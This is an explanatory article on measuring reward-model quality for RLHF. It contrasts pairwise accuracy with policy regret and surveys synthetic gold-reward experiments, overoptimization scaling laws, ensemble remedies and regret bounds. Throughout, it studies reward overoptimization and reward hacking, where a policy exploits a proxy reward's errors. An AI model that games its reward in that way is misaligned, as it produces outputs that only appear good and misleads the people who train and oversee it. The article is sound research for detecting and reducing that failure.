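# Measuring the regret of reward models with a synthetic gold reward

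## Reward models, pairwise accuracy and policy regret

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people evaluate a language model's outputs. Then a reward model learns to imitate their evaluations. Finally, an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score well. This last step requires far more evaluations than people could give, so the reward model provides them instead.

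A reward model contains errors, and optimizing a language model against it can turn those errors into worse responses. Developers therefore want to know how good a reward model is before they spend money training on it. They usually measure its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. This doesn't establish whether training on the reward model will produce a good language model. To check that, researchers need a true reward to compare against, so they choose a reward function, usually another reward model, and treat it as the truth. They call this the gold reward, and they call the imperfect reward model under test the proxy.

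### Learning a score from comparisons

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual construction. Developers copy a language model and replace its last layers with a linear layer that outputs one number. The training data consist of prompts, each with a response that a labeller chose and one that the labeller rejected. Nobody writes down a score, so something has to connect scores to choices, and that something is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and a reward function $r$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to

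$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training lowers the average of $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})})$, which is large when the rejected response has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher.

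The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shift each reward model's scores so that the starting language model scores zero on average, and then compare the reward models.

A single comparison doesn't show how much better one response is than the other. Casper and colleagues give an example in which actions of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise counts them as worthless. Comparisons will favour A, although B has the higher expected reward.

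### Two ways to use the score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so it can be treated as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects actions.

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler use of a reward model and doesn't change the policy's weights. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines it as generating n responses independently from the policy and returning the one with the highest proxy score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score, or making any other change that preserves their order, leaves the output unchanged.

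Policy-gradient training does change the weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected score. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, the estimate of that direction is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from each score, ideally the score the policy can expect on that prompt, reduces the noise. A response that beats the baseline then tends to become more likely and one below it less likely. PPO, long the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains an extra neural network to estimate the baseline, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains; RLOO and GRPO are newer members of the family. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the common objective as

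$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ the initial one, and $\lambda$ the price of moving away from it. Some experiments set this price to zero.

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one. To compute it, one samples responses from the optimized policy, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under that policy to its probability under the initial policy, and averages the results. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives as an upper bound. With natural logarithms, this is about 0.64 for best-of-4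 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000, so even choosing among 1,000 responses keeps the policy fairly close to the initial one.

Gao and colleagues found that policy-gradient training required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and also the same later deterioration. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to reward. They conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing how hard two methods have optimized.

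### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the gold reward. For one prompt, Razin and colleagues define it as the probability that $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ and $r_{\text{gold}}(x,y) - r_{\text{gold}}(x,y')$ have the same sign for a pair $y, y'$ drawn from a chosen distribution. For a set of prompts, it is the average of the per-prompt accuracies. The definition doesn't specify the distribution, and a proxy can have quite different accuracies on pairs from different sources.

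In practice, the gold order comes from labels. RewardBench, introduced by Lambert and colleagues, pairs each prompt with one response that people have verified as better and one that is worse. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, so random scores are right half the time. The best open model at the time scored 89. Models score about 20 points lower on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025). Some tests compare one good response with several bad ones and count a success only if the good response scores highest. With three bad responses, random scores succeed 25% of the time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in its definition.

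Accuracy is popular largely because measuring it requires only preference labels, which people can provide, and no access to the true reward. The direct alternative is to train a full policy on each reward model and evaluate the resulting policy, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls very costly.

### Policy regret

Policy regret is the gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward itself. A fair comparison has to hold the amount of optimization constant, since otherwise a lightly trained policy would look bad merely for having been lightly trained. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, do this with a limit on KL divergence. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected gold reward of policy $\pi$. Among all policies within the same divergence $\lambda$ of the initial policy (here a distance, no longer a price), let $J_{\max}$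 and $J_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest values. Then

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}.$$

Zero means that the proxy led to a policy as good as any within reach, and one means that it led to the worst.

Searching every policy within a given divergence is infeasible, so Wen and colleagues estimate regret as one minus the normalised drop ratio (NDR). The NDR is the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold reward itself with identical settings. The scale differs slightly from that of the formula above, where a regret of one corresponds to the worst policy within reach. Here it corresponds to the initial policy, and a regret above one means that optimizing the proxy made the policy worse than it was at the start.

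A small example shows how weakly accuracy and regret can be related. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give four responses to a prompt, with gold rewards 1, 3, 6 and 10, averaging 5. Suppose also that a best-of-4 sample contains all four. Selecting by gold reward would pick the response with reward 10, a gain of 5 over the average. Proxies A and B below each misorder one of the six pairs of responses.

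| Proxy | Its ranking, best first (gold rewards) | Pairwise accuracy | Response returned | Gain over average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 1, 3 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| B | 6, 10, 3, 1 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 |
| C | 10, 1, 3, 6 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

Proxy A reverses the order of the two worst responses, but this causes no regret because best-of-4 never returns either of them. Proxy B reverses the two best, so best-of-4 loses four fifths of the attainable gain. Proxy C's pairwise accuracy is no better than chance, but its regret is zero because it still ranks the best response first.

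The regrets change under weaker optimization. If the policy draws only two different responses out of the four, A's mistake matters whenever those two are the 1 and the 3. Averaged over the six possible draws, A now has a regret of 0.13 and B has a regret of 0.27. A proxy's regret therefore depends on the method and strength of optimization.

Regret also depends on what counts as loss. Sriraman and Block argue for measuring policies by win rate, the probability that a policy's response beats one from a comparison policy, with ties counting half. Against the four responses above, the response scoring 10 has a win rate of 87.5%, the one scoring 6 has 62.5%, and an average draw has 50%. Proxy B, which picks the 6, then gets a third of the attainable gain, and its regret falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Win rate doesn't reflect how far the 10 is ahead of the 6.

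### Choosing among proxies

Developers who pick a reward model from a leaderboard cannot optimize the gold reward, so they need the model with the best test score to also yield the best policy. Selection regret measures how much they lose when it does not. Shang and colleagues define it as $100(R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}})/R_{\text{best}}$, where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest increase in gold reward from any candidate reward model and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the increase from the most accurate one.

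Suppose optimizing three proxies raises the gold reward by 3, 4 and 5 points respectively, while optimizing the gold reward directly would raise it by 10. If the second proxy has the highest accuracy and is selected, selection regret is 20%. Its policy regret is 60%, and choosing the best proxy would only reduce that to 50%. A test can therefore be very good for choosing among reward models even when all of them are poor.

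Choosing one option for all cases also differs from choosing separately in each case. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) studies evaluators that stand in for expensive real outcomes and constructs one that ranks three policies correctly on each of three tasks. Using it to pick a policy for each task loses nothing, but using it to pick a single policy to deploy on all tasks selects the worst of the three, because that choice depends on averages across tasks and the evaluator's score levels are wrong. Best-of-n resembles the task-by-task choice, and adopting a reward model for a training run resembles deployment.

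Researchers usually use a few standard statistics to summarise how accuracy relates to regret across many proxies. The same statistics can compare proxy and gold scores on the responses to one prompt. The three correlations below range from −1 to 1.

- The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.
- The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of their ranks, so it registers order and ignores distances.
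- The Kendall correlation is the number of pairs that both sets put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs.
- Mean reciprocal rank takes the policy trained on the most accurate proxy, finds its place among all the policies by gold reward, and averages one divided by that place over repeated trials, so that 1 means the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy.

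Without ties, the Kendall correlation is pairwise accuracy $A$ rescaled to $2A - 1$, as Viola notes. Proxies A and B in the example both have a Kendall correlation of 0.67 and a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with the gold reward. If each proxy's scores are the gold rewards with two values swapped, their Pearson correlations differ, at 0.91 for A and 0.65 for B, because the Pearson correlation depends on the size of the mistake.

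That does not solve the problem in general. Viola gives an example of two evaluators that have nearly the same Pearson correlation with reality, .954. Choosing task by task loses 6.7 percentage points of success with one and 20 with the other. Guarantees also weaken as the number of candidates grows. *RewardBench 2* has a correlation of .87 with later performance over 113 reward models, and Viola calculates that with that many candidates, any correlation below .987 is compatible with the largest possible loss. This is a worst case and does not mean that a large loss is likely.

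### Why regret needs a known gold reward

Every regret above is a difference between expected gold rewards, but human comparisons give only an order, not numerical rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula can convert how often people choose each option into differences in reward, but only by assuming that people's inconsistency follows that formula. Sriraman and Block doubt that a meaningful numerical reward exists when comparisons are the only evidence for it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that human preferences also drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular. No scoring function can reproduce circular preferences. People also disagree with each other, and Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three well-known RLHF projects.

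Calculating regret also requires a policy optimized directly for the true reward. Even a panel of perfectly consistent judges could not provide this, because best-of-1,000 selection on 1,000 prompts already takes a million evaluations. Gao and colleagues add that estimating preference probabilities accurately takes many labels, especially when the differences between policies are small. Developers can instead train a policy on the proxy and ask people how they like it. Casper and colleagues object that a bad result may then come from the optimization rather than the reward model. They also object that human approval serves as both the training signal and the test, so neither reveals a flaw in people's judgment.

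A gold reward that is a computer program removes these obstacles. It can score any response as often as the experimenter likes, and the experimenter can optimize a policy against it with the same settings as for the proxy. The experimenter can therefore measure both terms of the regret. However, the regret is relative to the gold reward and only as meaningful as that reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of story writing that uses a large learned evaluator as the gold reward, states that its results are relative to a "learned anchor" and not to an independent measure of human writing quality.

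## How a larger model is used as the gold reward

Most experiments with a learned gold reward follow a procedure that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. A trained reward model replaces the human labellers, and other reward models, usually smaller, are trained on its labels.

1. The experimenter chooses the gold model and keeps its weights fixed.
2. The initial policy writes two responses to each of many prompts. The gold model scores both, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen response of the pair.
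3. Each proxy trains on these pairs. It gets only the labels and not the gold scores, since human labellers would not supply scores either.
4. The experimenter optimizes the same initial policy against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling, policy-gradient training or both.
5. The gold model scores the responses of the optimized policies, usually at several points along the way and on prompts kept out of training.

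A regret also requires a run against the gold reward itself, which experiments that only ask when overoptimization begins can leave out.

The labels in step 2 can be fixed or random. Gao and colleagues always mark the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 gets the same label as a pair whose scores differ by 3. They also tried drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which makes the label of a very close pair close to random, but this gave noisier results. Because fixed labels don't record how far apart the gold scores are, the proxies' scores come out on the wrong scale, and Gao and colleagues had to rescale them afterwards.

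The choice in step 1 matters more, because any quirk of the gold model is treated as part of the true reward. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reduces this risk by averaging two gold reward models. It also repeats one set of results with each model alone, and the results point in the same direction.

### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took their gold model from InstructGPT, an early assistant the company trained with RLHF. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They left out two even smaller proxies that ordered pairs of responses hardly better than chance. All the models used the GPT-3 architecture. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they kept 10,000 of these only for testing the proxies.

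They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. They measured the distance as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold reward of the initial policy to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

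In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. Both values differ between the two methods and between proxies. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more gently, because a logarithm grows slowly. This formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

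Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula fairly strictly. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new results well. Their test of the reinforcement-learning formula was less strict. They fitted it to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula.

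Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence made training stop earlier on the same curve but didn't improve the curve.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. When optimization raises the proxy score by one point, the gold reward then rises by

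$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points on average. If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, two thirds of the apparent improvement is real. Noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly, which lowers $\alpha$, but it never makes the gold reward fall. For the fall they mainly blame responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. A proxy may have learned from ordinary responses that longer is better, for example, and go on rewarding length when the responses have become far too long.

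The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold reward can vary erratically as n increases. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked one about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above the correct answer, a sponge.

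### Reading a regret off the curves

The curve for a proxy shows how much optimizing that proxy increased the gold reward. Regret compares this increase with the increase from optimizing the gold reward directly, at the same distance. For best-of-n, the increase from optimizing the gold reward directly is the expected maximum of n random draws, which is easy to estimate if gold scores are roughly normally distributed.

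Take invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and measure gold reward in standard deviations.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain from selecting by proxy | Gain from selecting by gold | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.54 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 0.61 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 4.27 | 0.73 |

The proxy's curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, or n of about 1,400. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 lowers the gold reward by only 0.09, but regret rises from 0.61 to 0.73 because selection by the gold reward keeps improving. Regret is also substantial at n = 10, long before the gold reward starts to fall. An experiment can therefore show large regret without overoptimization. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, for instance, the gold reward under best-of-n did not rise and then fall at any n up to 256.

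### Why the gold model is usually larger

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give the usual reason for making the gold model much larger than the proxies. Human preferences are too complex for a neural network of limited size to capture fully, and a much larger gold model likewise produces a reward that the proxies are too small to capture fully. A proxy of the same size as the gold model, built from the same pretrained model, might copy it almost exactly after enough labels, leaving little error to study.

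Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of data and models for simulating RLHF. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and their policy had 1.4 billion. They used 46,000 prompts with two responses each. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the gold labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. The trained proxies then agreed with held-out labels between 60% and 75% of the time. Measuring regret at high n takes a lot of computation even without human labellers. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

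To test a remedy for overoptimization, Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data from different random starting points and combined their scores. One version used the lowest of the five scores, and another used the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, combining scores raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones, compared with a single proxy. Both versions avoided overoptimization in that setting, but a plain average did not when labels were flipped. In PPO training, the first two versions also needed a small KL penalty to avoid it.

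*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses the same 7-billion-parameter gold model and a similar gap in size, with proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues cite this gap to justify using the gold model in place of people. They study what happens when developers repeat the whole procedure. In each of four rounds, the latest policy writes responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labels them, a new proxy trains on the labels, and PPO optimizes a 410-million-parameter policy against that proxy.

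Gao and colleagues had predicted from their curve that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Under this formula, each extra round should help less. Wolf and colleagues found shrinking gains, with little improvement after the third round for most methods, but this isn't a direct test of the formula. The best results came from restarting the policy from its initial weights in every round and training the proxy on the labels from all rounds so far, which gave the proxy more data each time. The gold reward fell below zero in the first round once KL divergence passed about 200, but stayed positive in the fourth, although some overoptimization remained.

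The right size gap between the gold model and the proxy is a matter of judgment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a gold model with 8 billion parameters for proxies of 1 billion and 1.5 billion. For proxies of 2.8 billion and 3 billion, it switches to GPT-4.1 Nano, a commercial OpenAI model, on the grounds that the gold model must be more capable than the proxy. The switch keeps the gap wide, but the small and large proxies are then trained on different rewards, so a difference between them could come from the change of gold model.

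In many experiments, the gold reward model is the same size as the proxy. Wen and colleagues start all the reward models in their main experiments from the same model with 8 billion parameters and use each in turn as the gold reward. Shang and colleagues use ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward for other public reward models. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) repeats one experiment with ArmoRM and two other public models as the gold reward, each with 8 billion parameters. These designs work because a proxy can differ from the gold reward for reasons other than size. A larger gold model is likely to be better than the proxy, but its size doesn't bring its scores any closer to a person's judgments.

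### How the gain depends on the amount of preference data

Proxies improve with more labels, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes were barely better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxy, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a formula from a simplified model of the problem. Imagine a large stock of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only a share $p$ of them is suitable for any given prompt. A data set contains $M$ comparisons, and somebody chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The optimized policy may be at most a KL divergence of $K$ away from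 the initial one. Its expected gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The two terms in the minimum come from separate arguments. The initial policy picks responses without access to their rewards, so those rewards are normally distributed around the average. Raising the mean of such a distribution by $\Delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so a KL divergence of $K$ can raise it by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why the curves of Gao and colleagues initially rise with the square root of KL divergence.

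The other argument is based on the number of responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the policy can expect only average reward from them. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of every response they included, the policy could do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ random draws. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the average.

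Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons come close to this limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which uses all $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, or one from a smaller random group if $K$ is too low for that. When $K$ and the amount of data are large, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. The same holds when labels are random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, though it may take more data.

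The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. If 1% of responses suit a prompt, the gain is at most 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and at most 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. The useful amount of optimization, measured in KL divergence, is about $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons increase it by only about 2.3 units.

The limit also implies a minimum regret. Selecting the best of 8,192 responses by the gold reward would gain about 3.8 standard deviations. In the example above, a proxy trained on 600 comparisons can gain at most 2.3 standard deviations, so its regret is at least 0.4, however well it was trained. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is above 3.8 and no longer rules out a regret of zero.

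The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, comparing two responses gives no information about a third, even one that closely resembles either of them, but a reward model is meant to generalize to new responses. Only $p$ allows for any carry-over between prompts, and nobody can measure it directly. The derivation also doesn't explain why gold reward falls, because its proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected gold reward.

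Aouad and colleagues tested whether real reward models follow the formula. They used a public reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate model with 4 billion parameters generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They varied the amount of data by changing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000 while keeping the number of pairs per prompt the same. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to select among them, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any n.

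For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A line in $\sqrt{M}$ accounted for 80.3% and a line in $M$ for 57.1%, which clearly rules out both kinds of growth. But a line in $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ rise almost in proportion, so data in this range can hardly distinguish them. For the larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted slightly better than $\log M$, and the difference was statistically significant.

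The formula fitted less well with random labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones. It accounted for 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, compared with the 97% to 99% given in the abstract. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better than the formula. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more data before the pattern appears clearly.

They tested best-of-n and exponential tilting, without training any policy. Exponential tilting gives each sampled response a weight proportional to $e^{b\,r}$, where $r$ is its proxy score and $b$ sets the strength of optimization. This approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. It leaves out problems that arise in actual training, and it can only reweight responses the initial policy already wrote.

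### Ways of making proxies differ

To relate accuracy to regret, an experiment needs several proxies of different quality. Each way of producing them simulates a different problem that developers face.

| What differs between proxies | Example | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Gao and colleagues: 3 million to 3 billion parameters | A reward model too small for the preferences it has to learn |
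| Amount of data | Aouad and colleagues: 600 to 300,000 comparisons | A limited labelling budget |
| Flipped labels | Wen and colleagues: ten reward models, each with a different share of labels flipped | Careless or disagreeing labellers |
| Source of training responses | Wolf and colleagues: new responses from the latest policy in each round | Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes |
| Everything at once | Shang and colleagues: 13 public reward models | Choosing a reward model from a leaderboard |

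Flipping labels is easy and lets the experimenter control label quality exactly, but mistakes made by flipping at random have no pattern. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the correct answer remains the more common one for every kind of pair, and a proxy with enough data can still learn it. Random flips therefore have much the same effect as a smaller data set. Real labellers also make mistakes with a pattern, such as preferring confident or long responses, and more data doesn't remove those. Drawing labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities is a little more realistic, because it puts most of the mistakes on pairs of nearly equal responses, but it still doesn't favour any particular kind of bad response.

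The source of the proxy's training responses determines how far the policy can move before the proxy has to score unfamiliar text. In the standard procedure, the responses come from the initial policy, so the proxy is most accurate when optimization begins. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* starts with a larger mismatch, because its proxies are trained on human-written stories but score stories written by the policy. Its gold model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of stories that Reddit users had written and voted on. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled further pairs of human-written stories to train proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

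Unlike the others, this gold model reads two stories and picks the better one, without giving a score. The policies therefore learn directly from the proxies' choices between pairs of newly generated responses, a method called online direct preference optimization. The gold model then judges many pairs of the policies' stories, and the results are used to give each policy an Elo rating, as in chess. These ratings show which policy the gold model favours and by how much, but they depend on which other policies are compared. Without a policy trained on the gold model's own choices, they can't be used to calculate regret.

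Public reward models are the most realistic proxies, because they have the mixture of flaws that a developer would meet. However, their disagreements with the gold reward may not be errors. In the standard procedure, each proxy is trained to match the gold reward, so any disagreement is a failure to learn it. The developers of public reward models weren't trying to match the gold reward and used different data from different labellers, so a disagreement may only mean that two groups wanted different things. Public models also differ in size, data and training method all at once, which makes it impossible to tell which property caused a high regret.

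The way proxies are made to differ can affect the result. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues varied either the proxies' size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, or the amount of training data, from one tenth of the data set to all of it. Accuracy predicted regret under best-of-n much less well when the amount of data varied. They suggest that those proxies were too similar to each other. If all proxies have nearly the same accuracy, chance can easily change their order.

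### The normalised drop ratio

As a formula, the ratio with which Wen and colleagues estimate regret compares the expected gold reward $J$ of the initial policy $\pi_0$ with that of the two policies optimized, with the same settings, against the proxy and against the gold reward:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Suppose the initial policy has an average gold reward of 0.2 and optimizing the gold reward raises it to 1.8, a gain of 1.6. Optimizing a proxy instead raises it to 1.4, a gain of 1.2, so the proxy's NDR is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and its regret is 0.25. Optimizing another proxy lowers the gold reward from 0.2 to −0.2, so its NDR is −0.25 and its regret is 1.25.

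The name is misleading, since a higher ratio means a smaller drop. Wen and colleagues found that more accurate reward models tend to have a higher NDR, and therefore lower regret. But they present the ratio as a measure of regret and write that accuracy and regret are positively related, which, taken literally, would mean that more accurate reward models produce worse policies. The sentence explaining their formula also swaps the two optimized policies, but the formula makes sense only in the form given above.

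Dividing by the gain from the gold reward makes results comparable between gold models whose scores have different scales, but it also makes the ratio unreliable when that gain is small. If optimizing the gold reward raises the gold score by only 0.1, an error of 0.05 in measuring the proxy's gain changes the NDR by 0.5.

The formal definition of regret requires allowing the same KL divergence, which using the same settings doesn't quite guarantee. In best-of-n it nearly does, because n largely determines the divergence. In PPO, two runs with identical settings can end up at different distances from the initial policy, and the ratio then reflects both the quality of the proxy and how far each run moved.

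The policy trained on the gold reward is also only a reference point and may not be the best achievable policy, since training can stop too early or get stuck. Shang and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training on the gold reward itself can stall for a very long time at mediocre responses, and that training on a proxy that wrongly scores those responses low can reach a high gold reward sooner. If the proxy's policy reached 2.0 in the example above, its NDR would be 1.125 and its regret −0.125. A negative regret of this kind means that the reference policy was poor, not that the proxy is more accurate than the gold reward.

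Best-of-n avoids this problem when both selections use the same n responses, since no proxy can pick a response with a gold reward above the highest in the set. *Pointwise or Pairwise* relies on this, storing 1,000 responses to each prompt and defining regret as the gold reward of the best stored response minus that of the selected one. This regret is in units of gold reward rather than a ratio, but it can never be negative because the best stored response is known exactly.

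## Bounds on regret from pairwise accuracy in best-of-n selection

Accuracy is much easier to measure than regret, and for best-of-n selection it can be used to calculate regret, but the result depends on which mistakes the proxy makes. If its errors are random noise, a proxy with 75% accuracy achieves about 71% of the attainable gain. When nothing is known about the errors, even a proxy with 99% accuracy could lose the whole gain if there are 15 or more candidates.

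### When the errors are random noise

Wen and colleagues analyse a proxy whose score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues used the same noise model to explain why only part of a proxy's apparent improvement is real. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy score and gold reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. This correlation is 1 without noise and falls towards 0 as noise is added.

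Accuracy determines $\rho$. Take two random responses and subtract one's scores from the other's. The difference in proxy score and the difference in gold reward are again normal, with the same correlation $\rho$. The proxy orders the pair correctly if the two differences have the same sign, and a standard formula for two correlated normal variables gives the probability of this as

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = \sin\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

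The correlation in turn determines the gain. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Best-of-n picks a response whose proxy score is, on average, $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean. Its gold reward is then $\rho\, m_n$ standard deviations above the mean on average, because a response's expected gold reward is only $\rho$ times as far out as its proxy score. Selecting by the gold reward itself would gain $m_n$ standard deviations. The factor $m_n$ cancels, which leaves an NDR of

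$$\text{NDR} = \sin\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

for every $n$.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of attainable gold gain (NDR) | Regret | Share of the proxy's apparent improvement that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

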